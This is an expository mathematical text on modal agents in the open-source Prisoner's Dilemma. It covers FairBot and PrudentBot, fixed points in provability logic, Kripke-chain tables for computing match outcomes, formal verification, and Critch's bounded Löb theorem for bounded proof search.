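Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent is a modal agent if a fully modalized formula describes its move in terms of the opponent's moves, its own move and the moves of simpler modal agents against the same opponent. The restriction therefore excludes no agents that could be defined using the last two kinds of terms. The proof removes these extra terms in two steps.

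1. Each simpler agent has a formula of its own, which gives its move against Z in terms of Z's moves. Substituting these formulas leaves [X(Z)] as the only term that is not a move of Z.
2. The fixed-point theorem solves the resulting equation for [X(Z)]. The solution differs from the original formula only inside boxes, so it is still fully modalized.

The sentence [X(Z)] and the solution satisfy the same equation, so PA proves them equivalent. (The uniqueness result still holds when the equation contains further variables, provided that the same sentences of PA replace them in both cases.)

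For P ↔ □(P ↔ Q), the recipe for fixed points first replaces the boxed part with ⊤, then substitutes ⊤ for P in □(P ↔ Q). This gives □(⊤ ↔ Q), or □Q, so the agent that looks for a proof that both agents make the same move is FairBot. The forum thread *is there only one fairbot* reports the same result for two other conditions, one from an early post by Slepnev and one by James Payor. Both look different from FairBot's definition but are equivalent to it in GL.

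### How two formulas determine a match

Suppose that X and Y are modal agents with formulas φ_X and φ_Y. The calculation of their match has four steps.

1. Solve the matches between Y and the simpler agents in X's definition, and between X and the simpler agents in Y's definition. Each of these matches has a lower total rank, so the process ends. The solutions are formulas without variables.
2. Put these solutions into φ_X and φ_Y. Two equations remain, one giving [X(Y)] in terms of [Y(X)] and the other giving [Y(X)] in terms of [X(Y)].
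3. Substitute the equation for [Y(X)] into the equation for [X(Y)]. The only unknown is now [X(Y)], and it lies inside boxes.
4. Take the fixed point ψ of this equation, which has no variables.

Barasz and colleagues prove that PA ⊢ [X(Y)] ↔ ψ, again by uniqueness. Solving PrudentBot's match with itself, for example, requires first solving its match with DefectBot. That in turn requires solving DefectBot's match with itself, which has the solution ⊥ and depends on no further matches.

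One of Arbital's examples pairs FairBot with a contrary agent N, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The equations [N(FB)] ↔ ¬□[FB(N)] and [FB(N)] ↔ □[N(FB)] together give [N(FB)] ↔ ¬□□[N(FB)]. The fixed point is ¬□□⊥, the statement that PA+1 is consistent. This is true, so N cooperates, but PA does not prove it, so FairBot defects. N gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. Arbital gives an equivalent fixed point but mistakenly calls it arithmetically false. The false formula is □¬□□⊥, which describes FairBot's move.

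The outcome depends on both the form of ψ and whether ψ is true. LaVictoire describes the convention as evaluating formulas under the assumptions that PA is consistent, PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound accepts all of these assumptions.

The steps never use the agents' source code. The programmer has to deal with details of language and encoding only once for each program, when showing that it satisfies its formula, rather than for every pair of programs.

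One participant in *is there only one fairbot* dislikes the modal presentation and would rather define agents as short Lisp programs that call a "prove" function. The function must always halt and must never return "yes" for a false statement, but it may fail to find proofs that exist. Agents defined this way are easier to run, but it is harder to predict how their matches will turn out. A "prove" function that always returns "no" meets both requirements, and with it FairBot behaves like DefectBot. In the modal version, □ stands for the existence of a proof, so the quality of the search cannot affect the result.

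### Behaviour instead of source code

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes two FairBots as reasoning about each other's behaviour rather than syntax. A theorem by Barasz and colleagues makes this precise for all modal agents. They call two agents Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every agent W, PA proves [Y(W)] ↔ [Z(W)]. They prove that every modal agent X treats such agents alike, meaning that PA proves [X(Y)] ↔ [X(Z)].

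Let φ be the modal formula that defines X. φ gives X's move against Y when its variables are replaced with sentences about how Y plays against X and against the simpler agents in X's definition. It gives X's move against Z when they are replaced with the corresponding sentences about Z. By assumption, PA proves each sentence about Y equivalent to its counterpart about Z. Provably equivalent sentences are interchangeable in a modal formula, even inside boxes, so the two resulting sentences are equivalent.

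The equivalence must be provable, not merely true. Consider an agent E that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, E always defects, like DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. A modal agent can therefore treat the two differently. An agent that cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X defects against DefectBot will cooperate with DefectBot and defect against E.

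It follows that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. If we add the redundant clause "and 0 = 0" to the formula that defines CliqueBot, the new agent still compares its opponent with the original CliqueBot's text, so PA proves that both agents make the same move against every opponent. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the new agent, because the new agent's text differs from its own.

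Two independently written CliqueBots would not prove this point, because they behave differently against the same opponents. In *49*, an interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) compares the program "if equal to me, cooperate, else defect" with "if unequal to me, defect, else cooperate". Each program cooperates only with its own text, even though the two look like wordings of the same rule. A behavioural agent could therefore consistently cooperate with one and defect against the other.

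Oesterheld says in the interview that work on program equilibrium usually treats robustness informally. Researchers want cooperation to survive a change of spacing or punctuation, but they rarely specify which changes it should survive. For modal agents, the theorem gives one answer, namely any change that PA proves does not affect the opponent's behaviour.

### Why PrudentBot refers to DefectBot

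PrudentBot's reference to a third agent looks like an inelegant addition, and Barasz and colleagues asked whether an agent of rank 0 could do as well. They found that none can:

*If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA ⊢ [X(FB)], then PA ⊢ [X(CB)].*

Since X has rank 0, a formula φ with one variable gives its move against every opponent. The full proof is:

1. PA ⊢ [X(CB)] ↔ φ(⊤), because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
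2. PA ⊢ [X(FB)] ↔ φ(□[X(FB)]), because FairBot's move against X is □[X(FB)].
3. PA ⊢ □[X(FB)], by necessitation from the assumption that PA ⊢ [X(FB)].
4. PA ⊢ □[X(FB)] ↔ ⊤, from line 3.
5. PA ⊢ φ(□[X(FB)]) ↔ φ(⊤), because provably equivalent sentences are interchangeable.
6. PA ⊢ [X(FB)] ↔ [X(CB)], from lines 1, 2 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ [X(CB)], from line 6 and the assumption.

The theorem assumes that X's cooperation with FairBot is provable. This holds whenever the two cooperate with each other, because FairBot defects unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Every rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot therefore also cooperates with CooperateBot.

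An agent of rank 0 uses only what is provable about its opponent's move against it. Once PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, so this information does not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. They differ in how they treat other agents. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot but FairBot does not, and PrudentBot tests for this difference.

More than one rank-0 agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A participant in *is there only one fairbot* said that FairBot is the only such agent, up to equivalence in GL, if the formula has no nested boxes. With nesting, there are others, such as the agent that cooperates if and only if □□Q is true, where Q is the opponent's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. The agent's move against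 DefectBot is □□⊥, so PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency.

### FairBots that use different theories

A short derivation in modal notation shows why two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other. Suppose the first uses PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA, and the second uses PA+1, which adds ¬□⊥. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

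1. A ↔ □(□⊥ → B), since the FairBot with the false axiom cooperates if its theory proves B.
2. B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A), since the FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates if PA+1 proves A.
3. □B → A and □A → B. Whatever PA proves, it also proves under an additional hypothesis.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by the same argument from Löb's theorem as for two FairBots that both use PA.

Both theories include PA, so both prove A ∧ B, and each search succeeds.

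In general, the shared core is a theory S for which Löb's theorem holds. S must prove the two implications in line 3, with □ read as provability in S, and each agent's theory must prove everything that S proves. In the example, S is PA. The proof of cooperation never uses the agents' additional axioms.

Two FairBots cooperate when one is based on PA and the other on PA+1, but the same difference in theories can make two PrudentBots defect against each other. Suppose that the first PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1 for its two tests and the second uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second defects against DefectBot because PA+1 does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving this defection requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that the second PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so the first defects against the second. The second finds no proof that the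 first cooperates, so it defects as well.

As a partial remedy, LaVictoire and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot keep PA for testing whether the opponent cooperates with it, and use a much higher PA+n for testing whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot then cooperates with more agents and remains unexploitable, since it still requires a PA proof that the opponent cooperates. For any fixed n, however, a FairBot that searches in PA+n or a stronger theory in the series still fails the DefectBot test, although the original FairBot would cooperate with that agent.

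### Should an agent defect against CooperateBot?

PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, and FairBot gets 2. Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's generosity is a fault, using the example of a person with a common cold who is deciding whether to go out. The person would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus could mutate and make the person so ill that they had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but viruses very rarely do this. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

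The example is admittedly facetious, but it is meant to illustrate a general point. The world has no built-in division between agents and everything else, and almost anything can be described as CooperateBot in some suitable game. LaVictoire writes that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. The argument does not apply to beings whose welfare matters to the player but who cannot make their actions depend on the player's. If the player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

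LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot might not be seen as a serious fault. If the aim is only to sustain cooperation in equilibrium, FairBot already succeeds. Any program that plays against FairBot gets at most 2, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium, and replacing both with PrudentBots does not change either player's payoff. PrudentBot does better only against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, and its extra test means it loses the cooperation of some harmless agents, such as the FairBot that uses PA+1.

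*Yet More Modal Combat* includes a discussion of EsotericBot, an agent that cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it and a certain theory W does not prove that the opponent does so. A FairBot can cooperate with EsotericBot only if the FairBot's own theory proves that W fails to prove something, which implies that W is consistent. FairBots whose theories are too weak to prove this lose the benefit of cooperation. One commenter suspects that the design has "gone too far with defecting against people who obviously cooperate".

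A comment on LaVictoire's announcement makes a more direct case for generosity. It describes a series of agents that imitate tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's previous move. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent's move against the level below and copies that move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, which then defects too, and mutual defection continues at every higher level. FairBot provably cooperates with level 0, so level 1 provably cooperates with FairBot, and mutual cooperation continues at every higher level. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains one point against level 0 and loses one point against every level above it. In a population of these agents, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only if CooperateBots outnumber all the imitators combined.

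## Calculating outcomes without searching for proofs

Settling a match with the fixed-point theorem requires solving an equation and then deciding whether the resulting formula is true. A table of truth values does both. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to truth tables in propositional logic, which can be used to check whether a formula always holds without deriving it. In a table for provability logic, the rows are numbered, and the value of □φ in a row depends on the values of φ in the rows before it.

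### The chain of worlds

Kripke semantics, named after the logician Saul Kripke, assigns each formula a truth value at each of several "worlds". A relation determines which worlds a given world can see, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. For matches between modal agents, one simple arrangement is enough. The worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each world sees exactly the worlds with lower numbers:

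*□φ is true at world n if and only if φ is true at every world below n.*

The other connectives work within each world as they do in propositional logic. World 0 sees no worlds, so every formula that begins with a box is true there, even □⊥. (The trees in Solovay's proof have their root at the bottom and □ looks upwards. The chain is a tree without branches, numbered from the other end.)

| World | ⊥ | □⊥ | □□⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
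|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | false |

The columns for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are the same, so the two formulas are equivalent. This is the equivalence behind Gödel's sentence, and proving it in GL took Löb's axiom.

Let □ⁿ⊥ stand for ⊥ preceded by n boxes. It is true at the worlds below n and false from n upward. World 0 therefore represents the hypothesis that PA is inconsistent, world 1 that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, world 2 that PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. All these hypotheses are false if PA is sound, but PA cannot refute any of them. To refute the hypothesis for world n, PA would have to prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false.

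### How to read a column

For a formula φ without variables, the column shows three things:

| Column for φ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| true at every world | PA proves φ |
| true from world n upward | PA+n proves φ |
| settles on true, or on false | φ is in fact true, or in fact false |

One half of the top line is the claim that a theorem never has "false" in its column. It is enough to check this for the axioms and rules of GL, and only Löb's axiom takes any thought. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at world n, so that □A → A is true at every world below n. At world 0, □A is true, so A is true. If n is above 1, then □A is true at world 1, so A is true there too, and the argument continues up to world n−1. Hence □A is true at world n.

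The argument would fail if a world could see itself. Suppose A is false at a world that sees only itself. Then □A is false there, so □A → A and □(□A → A) are both true, and Löb's axiom fails. *A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light*, by Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, gives a machine-checked proof that Löb's axiom holds in exactly those arrangements of worlds whose relation is transitive and Noetherian, meaning that it has no infinite ascending chains.

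The other half is that PA proves every variable-free formula that is true at every world. The proof reduces each such formula to a propositional combination of the formulas □ⁿ⊥.

1. GL proves □ⁿ⊥ → □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ for every n. The only patterns of truth values that respect all these implications are the ones found at the worlds of the chain. So if a combination of these formulas is true at every world, GL proves it.
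2. Let A be such a combination. If A is true at every world, GL proves A and therefore □A, so □A is equivalent to ⊤.
3. Otherwise, let n be the lowest world at which A is false. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true only below n, where A is also true, GL proves □ⁿ⊥ → A. Necessitation and distribution give □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □A.
4. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at world n, where A is false too. So GL proves A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥), and hence □A → □(□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥). Löb's axiom turns this into □A → □ⁿ⁺¹⊥.
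5. By lines 3 and 4, □A is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

We can rewrite any variable-free formula in this way, starting with the innermost boxes. If the formula is true at every world, GL proves it by line 1, and PA proves its translation.

The reading for PA+n follows from this. PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. The hypothesis ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false below world n, so the implication holds there whether or not φ does. From world n upward the hypothesis is true, so the implication holds only where φ does.

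Every column eventually stops changing, because its values depend on finitely many formulas □ⁿ⊥, each of which is false from some world onward. If the column for φ stays true from world n onward, PA+n proves φ, and if it stays false from world n onward, PA+n proves ¬φ. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound also accepts what PA+n proves, so the final value in the column is φ's actual truth value. At every world some PA+n is inconsistent, so no single world represents the actual situation.

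The chain is enough only because these formulas have no variables. The formula □(⊡p → q) ∨ □(⊡q → p), where ⊡p is again short for p ∧ □p, is true throughout the chain, whatever values p and q take at each world. But GL does not prove it, because a tree with two branches refutes it.

### The algorithm

In a match, one can fill in the columns for the moves without first finding the moves' formulas. A modal agent's formula is fully modalized, so its move at world n depends only on what happens at lower worlds. The definitions therefore determine row 0, then row 1, and so on. GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ) for the fixed point ψ, so ψ's column satisfies this equivalence at every world. Only one column does, so ψ's column must be the same as the one computed from the definitions.

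The calculation for agents X and Y goes as follows:

1. List the moves to be calculated. These are the moves of X and Y against each other, the moves in their matches with the simpler agents in their definitions, and any further moves that those matches depend on.
2. Make a column for each move and for each boxed formula that occurs in the definitions.
3. In row 0, mark every box true. Calculate the moves from these values by propositional logic.
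4. In each later row, mark a box true if, in the row before, both the box and the formula inside it were true. Otherwise mark it false. Then calculate the moves.
5. Stop when two successive rows have the same values for all boxes. The moves in the last row are the outcome.

A box that has turned false never becomes true again. If □φ is false at world n, then φ is false at some lower world, and every world above n sees that world too. Each row depends only on the values of the boxes in the row before, so once a row repeats those values, all later rows do the same. Until then, at least one box turns false at each step, so with N boxed subformulas the table is constant from row N at the latest. No smaller bound works in general, since □ᴺ⊥ has N boxed subformulas and first becomes false at world N. The WaitFairBot agents use formulas of this kind to delay cooperating until a chosen world.

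Each row takes one pass through the formulas and there are at most N+1 rows, so the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the formulas' total length. This bound covers only the calculation of the outcome, not the time the players would need to search for their proofs. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for deciding arbitrary formulas with variables, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. The table also avoids writing out the fixed points, which can become very long as one solution is substituted into another.

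### FairBot's matches

When FairBot plays itself, its move satisfies [FB(FB)] ↔ □[FB(FB)].

| World | □[FB(FB)] | [FB(FB)] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C |
| 1 | true | C |

There is one box, so row 1 determines the outcome. Both copies of FairBot cooperate at every world, and PA proves that they cooperate. The table rules out mutual defection, which had seemed just as consistent with FairBot's pseudocode. FairBot defects against itself at a world only if it defects at a lower world, so there can be no lowest world at which it defects.

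Against DefectBot, the equation is [FB(DB)] ↔ □[DB(FB)], and DefectBot defects at every world.

| World | [DB(FB)] | □[DB(FB)] | [FB(DB)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | true | C |
| 1 | D | false | D |
| 2 | D | false | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, because PA is inconsistent there and so proves that DefectBot cooperates. At every world from 1 upward, FairBot defects. So FairBot actually defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves this but PA does not.

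Boxes can only change from true to false, but a player's move can change in either direction. For example, the contrary agent N cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Against FairBot, N's move is ¬□[FB(N)], and FairBot's move is □[N(FB)].

| World | □[FB(N)] | □[N(FB)] | [N(FB)] | [FB(N)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | true | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | C | D |
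| 3 | false | false | C | D |

N has the same column as ¬□□⊥, the fixed point found earlier by substitution. With two boxes, the match does not settle until row 2, the latest row the bound allows.

### PrudentBot's matches

PrudentBot cooperates with X if □[X(PB)] and □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]) are both true. The second condition concerns how X treats DefectBot, and the formula inside its box appears as "test" in the tables below. Since ¬□⊥ is false at world 0, the test is true there even if X cooperates with DefectBot.

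Against **DefectBot**, the test is true everywhere, because DefectBot defects against its own copy.

| World | □[DB(PB)] | □test | [PB(DB)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C |
| 1 | false | true | D |
| 2 | false | true | D |

PrudentBot therefore treats DefectBot exactly as FairBot does, cooperating at world 0 and defecting from world 1.

Against **FairBot**, the test uses FairBot's column from its match with DefectBot. FairBot's own move is □[PB(FB)].

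| World | [FB(DB)] | test | □test | □[FB(PB)] | [PB(FB)] | [FB(PB)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | true | true | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, which the test excludes, so the test is true at every world. Each player therefore cooperates if the other provably does, and both cooperate at every world.

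**PrudentBot against itself** gives the same pattern, because its column against DefectBot is identical to FairBot's.

| World | [PB(DB)] | test | □test | □[PB(PB)] | [PB(PB)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | D | true | true | true | C |
| 2 | D | true | true | true | C |

**CooperateBot** cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so it fails the test at every world except world 0.

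| World | □[CB(PB)] | test | □test | [PB(CB)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | true | false | true | C |
| 2 | true | false | false | D |
| 3 | true | false | false | D |

At world 1 PrudentBot still cooperates, because the □ test there depends only on world 0. It defects from world 2 onward. PA+2 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as Barasz and colleagues state. PA+1 does not, because any theory that proves this must also prove that PA+1 is consistent.

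The same column gives the answer to an exercise on Arbital, which is to work out whether an agent called TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Its move against DefectBot is □⊥, so its move against itself is □□⊥. That formula is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 onward, so TrollBot defects against itself.

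### PrudentBot with both tests in PA

Let PB₀ be a version of PrudentBot that makes both tests in PA. It drops the hypothesis ¬□⊥, and its formula is [PB₀(X)] ↔ □[X(PB₀)] ∧ □¬[X(DB)]. Against DefectBot it behaves like the original, cooperating at world 0 and defecting from world 1. Against itself it does not:

| World | [PB₀(DB)] | □¬[PB₀(DB)] | □[PB₀(PB₀)] | [PB₀(PB₀)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | C |
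| 1 | D | false | true | D |
| 2 | D | false | false | D |

The formula □¬[PB₀(DB)] is false at world 1 because PB₀ cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. It stays false at every higher world, so both copies defect. The original PrudentBot avoids this because its hypothesis ¬□⊥ is false at world 0, which excludes that world from the check.

The chain also shows that PB₀ defects against every modal agent. Every box is true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. It therefore cannot both cooperate with PB₀ and defect against DefectBot at every world, which means that PA never proves both of the statements PB₀ requires before it cooperates. In practice PB₀ behaves like DefectBot, although PA cannot prove this. PA+1 is the weakest theory in the series that can prove that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another.

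### All the outcomes

Each entry in the matrix gives the row agent's move, the column agent's move, and the smallest n for which PA+n proves both moves, in that order.

| | CB | DB | FB | PB | PB₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot (CB)** | C, C (0) | C, D (0) | C, C (0) | C, D (2) | C, D (1) |
| **DefectBot (DB)** | D, C (0) | D, D (0) | D, D (1) | D, D (1) | D, D (1) |
| **FairBot (FB)** | C, C (0) | D, D (1) | C, C (0) | C, C (0) | D, D (2) |
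| **PrudentBot (PB)** | D, C (2) | D, D (1) | C, C (0) | C, C (0) | D, D (2) |
| **PrudentBot, both tests in PA (PB₀)** | D, C (1) | D, D (1) | D, D (2) | D, D (2) | D, D (1) |

PA proves every case of mutual cooperation in the matrix, because FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only when there is a PA proof that the opponent does. Where an agent defects because its search fails, proving the outcome requires PA+1 or PA+2.

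When each of the five agents plays one match against every agent, including a copy of itself, with Howard's payoffs, PrudentBot scores 9, FairBot 8, DefectBot and PB₀ 7 each, and CooperateBot 4.

### Checks by machine

Barasz and colleagues report that a computer program two of them wrote, in the repository klao/provability, also checked their results. A program that calculates matches can confirm outcomes like those in the matrix, but running finitely many matches cannot establish a theorem about all modal agents, such as the theorem that no rank-0 agent achieves what PrudentBot does. Such a theorem needs a proof, which a proof assistant can check line by line.

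In 2026 A. M. Berns published ModalAgents, a library for the proof assistant Lean. It formalises the modal agents of the 2014 paper, with unlimited provability, so that Lean can check proofs about them. It has no evaluator that runs two agents and returns their moves, so it complements the 2014 paper's program but does not replace it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe ModalAgents as the closest earlier work to their own Lean formalisation, which deals with bounded searches.

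Automated provers for GL work directly on modal formulas. Bilotta and her co-authors built one as part of HOLMS, a library for the proof assistant HOL Light that covers seven modal logics. When the user enters a formula and chooses GL, the prover works backwards from the formula, using rules that mirror the truth conditions at worlds. If the search succeeds, HOL Light certifies that the formula is a theorem of GL. If it fails, the prover uses the failed attempt to construct an arrangement of worlds, and HOL Light verifies that the formula is false there. Because HOL Light checks both results, the user does not have to trust the search procedure.

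Bilotta and colleagues demonstrate the prover on formulas including □◇a → □b, where ◇a abbreviates ¬□¬a and means that PA does not refute a. The formula means that if PA proves that it does not refute some sentence, then it proves every sentence. This holds on the chain because ◇a is false at world 0, which makes □◇a false at every world above it, and □b is true at world 0, like any other boxed formula. A prover of this kind could also certify the GL theorem that makes two differently written FairBots cooperate. It would not check that two particular programs satisfy the theorem's premise, or that theorems of GL hold in PA.

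*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) presents complete Lean proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and of Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem, which links GL to arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi finished the proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025 and know of no earlier machine-checked one. Previous work had covered the modal side of GL, and existing formalisations of the second incompleteness theorem either assumed some of the necessary facts or used a theory of finite sets in place of arithmetic.

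Writing out derivations in a version of arithmetic defined inside Lean would have been extremely laborious. Saitou and Noguchi largely avoided this by showing that a sentence holds in every model of the theory, which implies that the theory proves it, by the completeness theorem of first-order logic. The table method saves work in the same way, by checking truth values at worlds to establish that PA has a proof.

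## The case for analysing bounded proof search directly

The tables in the previous section give the outcomes of matches between agents that nobody can run, because no program can finish searching through infinitely many proofs. When MIRI announced the first results on bounded agents, it acknowledged that some readers had objected to these infinitary methods and doubted that everything would carry over to finite computations. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call agents with unlimited resources "physically impossible". They study programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length, and they prove the outcomes of matches by tracking the lengths of the proofs.

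The main tool for analysing bounded proof search directly is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a preprint that became the journal article *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

### Bounded FairBot

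For each number k there is a bounded FairBot, written FBₖ here:

```
FB_k(X):
    for each text t of at most k characters, in alphabetical order:
        if t is a proof that X(FB_k) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

FBₖ always halts, because there are finitely many texts of at most k characters and checking whether a text is a proof is mechanical. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and it appears as DupocBot in later work. FBₖ looks for proofs in some system S that extends PA. If S is sound, FBₖ is unexploitable for every k, by the same argument as for FairBot.

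The value of k can change the outcome of a match. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), the mirror image of FBₖ. CUPOD defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With k = 10⁹, it defects, because the required proof is far shorter than a billion characters (about 200,000 pages). Similarly, FBₖ defects against CooperateBot when k is tiny and cooperates with it once k is large enough.

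### Why mutual defection looks certain

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several presentations, what happens when two copies of FBₖ play each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would return D (defect).

The usual reason for expecting FBₖ to defect against its copy is a regress. FBₖ cooperates only if it proves that the copy cooperates, the copy cooperates only if it proves that FBₖ cooperates, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it could not fit into k characters. Reducing the problem to smaller budgets doesn't help, because FBₖ's move depends only on what a search of length k finds. Both moves also seem consistent with the code. Someone who concludes from this that neither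 move has a short proof must also conclude that FBₖ defects, because it defects when its search fails.

Proof size is another reason to analyse bounded search directly. A proof that FBₖ cooperates would be much longer than k characters if it recorded the program's run step by step, which is the obvious way to prove what a program does. That run includes checking the successful proof, so the proof would have to contain a record of its own verification, along with records of all the failed attempts before it.

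These arguments do not account for proofs that establish what FBₖ does without tracing its execution. Löb's theorem supplies such a proof for the unbounded FairBot. Applying the theorem to FBₖ requires showing that the proof still exists when every search has a limit, and that it is short enough for FBₖ to find.

### A Löb theorem with budgets

Let □{n}φ be the arithmetical sentence that φ has a proof in S of at most n characters, and let ⊢ mean provability in S. The most direct adaptation of Löb's theorem, that ⊢ □{n}φ → φ implies ⊢ φ, is false. For any false φ and any fixed n, S can prove ¬□{n}φ by checking that no text of at most n characters proves φ. S therefore proves □{n}φ → φ, even though φ is false.

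Critch's theorem avoids the problem by treating a family of sentences at once. Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, f an increasing computable function, and lg the base-2 logarithm.

*Suppose that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of lg k. If, for some number k₁, ⊢ for all k > k₁, □{f(k)} p[k] → p[k], then, for some number k₂, ⊢ for all k > k₂, p[k].*

The premise now requires a single proof that covers every k above k₁. Checking finitely many texts gives a separate proof for each k, and these proofs get longer as k grows, so they don't form a single proof for all such k.

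The letter k also appears inside p, because a sentence about FBₖ mentions the length of the proofs that FBₖ looks for. In a note on his site, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that without this complication he could probably have derived the cooperation result quickly from earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák on finite consistency statements. He spent most of his effort working around the complication.

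The growth condition on f ensures that the budget is large enough for the sentences involved. In binary notation the number k takes up about lg k characters, and a proof of p[k] has to contain p[k]. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof would fit, and the premise would hold vacuously even for false sentences. (Critch and colleagues define the condition as exceeding *some* positive multiple of lg k. Taken literally, this is too weak for the same reason.)

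The theorem also assumes that S can express every computable function, can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to lg k, and allows abbreviations. The substantial assumption is that if φ has a proof of n characters, S can verify this fact in a proof of at most e(n) characters, where e is called the proof expansion function. The 2022 paper takes e to be linear, so the verification is at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's length. If e grows faster, the condition on f becomes stricter, and f(k) must outgrow e applied to any multiple of lg k.

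### The proof, step by step

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem line by line and gives each box a budget. It needs bounded versions of the laws of provability, in which c is a constant:

| Law | Bounded form |
|---|---|
| Instances | if ⊢ for all k, θ[k], then ⊢ for all k > 1, □{c lg k} θ[k] |
| Distribution | □{a}(φ → ψ) → (□{b}φ → □{c(a+b)}ψ) |
| Internal necessitation | □{a}φ → □{e(a)}□{a}φ |

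The argument relies mainly on the law of instances. A proof that θ[k] holds for all k has some fixed length. To get a proof for one particular k, we append a few lines in which the numeral for k replaces the variable, which adds only a constant multiple of lg k characters.

Next we choose a function g that outgrows every multiple of lg k, with g small enough that f(k) outgrows every multiple of g(k) + e(g(k)). When e is linear, the geometric mean of lg k and f(k) has both properties. Each line below is a theorem of S about all sufficiently large k, and c is a constant large enough for every line.

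1. ψ[k] ↔ (□{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k]). The diagonal lemma, with k as an extra variable, provides a formula ψ with this property.
2. □{c lg k} (ψ[k] → (□{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k])), by the law of instances from line 1.
3. □{g(k)} ψ[k] → □{c g(k)} (□{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k]), by distribution from line 2.
4. □{g(k)} ψ[k] → □{e(g(k))} □{g(k)} ψ[k], by internal necessitation.
5. □{g(k)} ψ[k] → □{c(g(k) + e(g(k)))} p[k], by distribution from lines 3 and 4.
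6. □{g(k)} ψ[k] → □{f(k)} p[k], because f(k) is larger than the budget in line 5.
7. □{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k], from line 6 and the premise of the theorem.
8. ψ[k], from line 7 and the other half of line 1.
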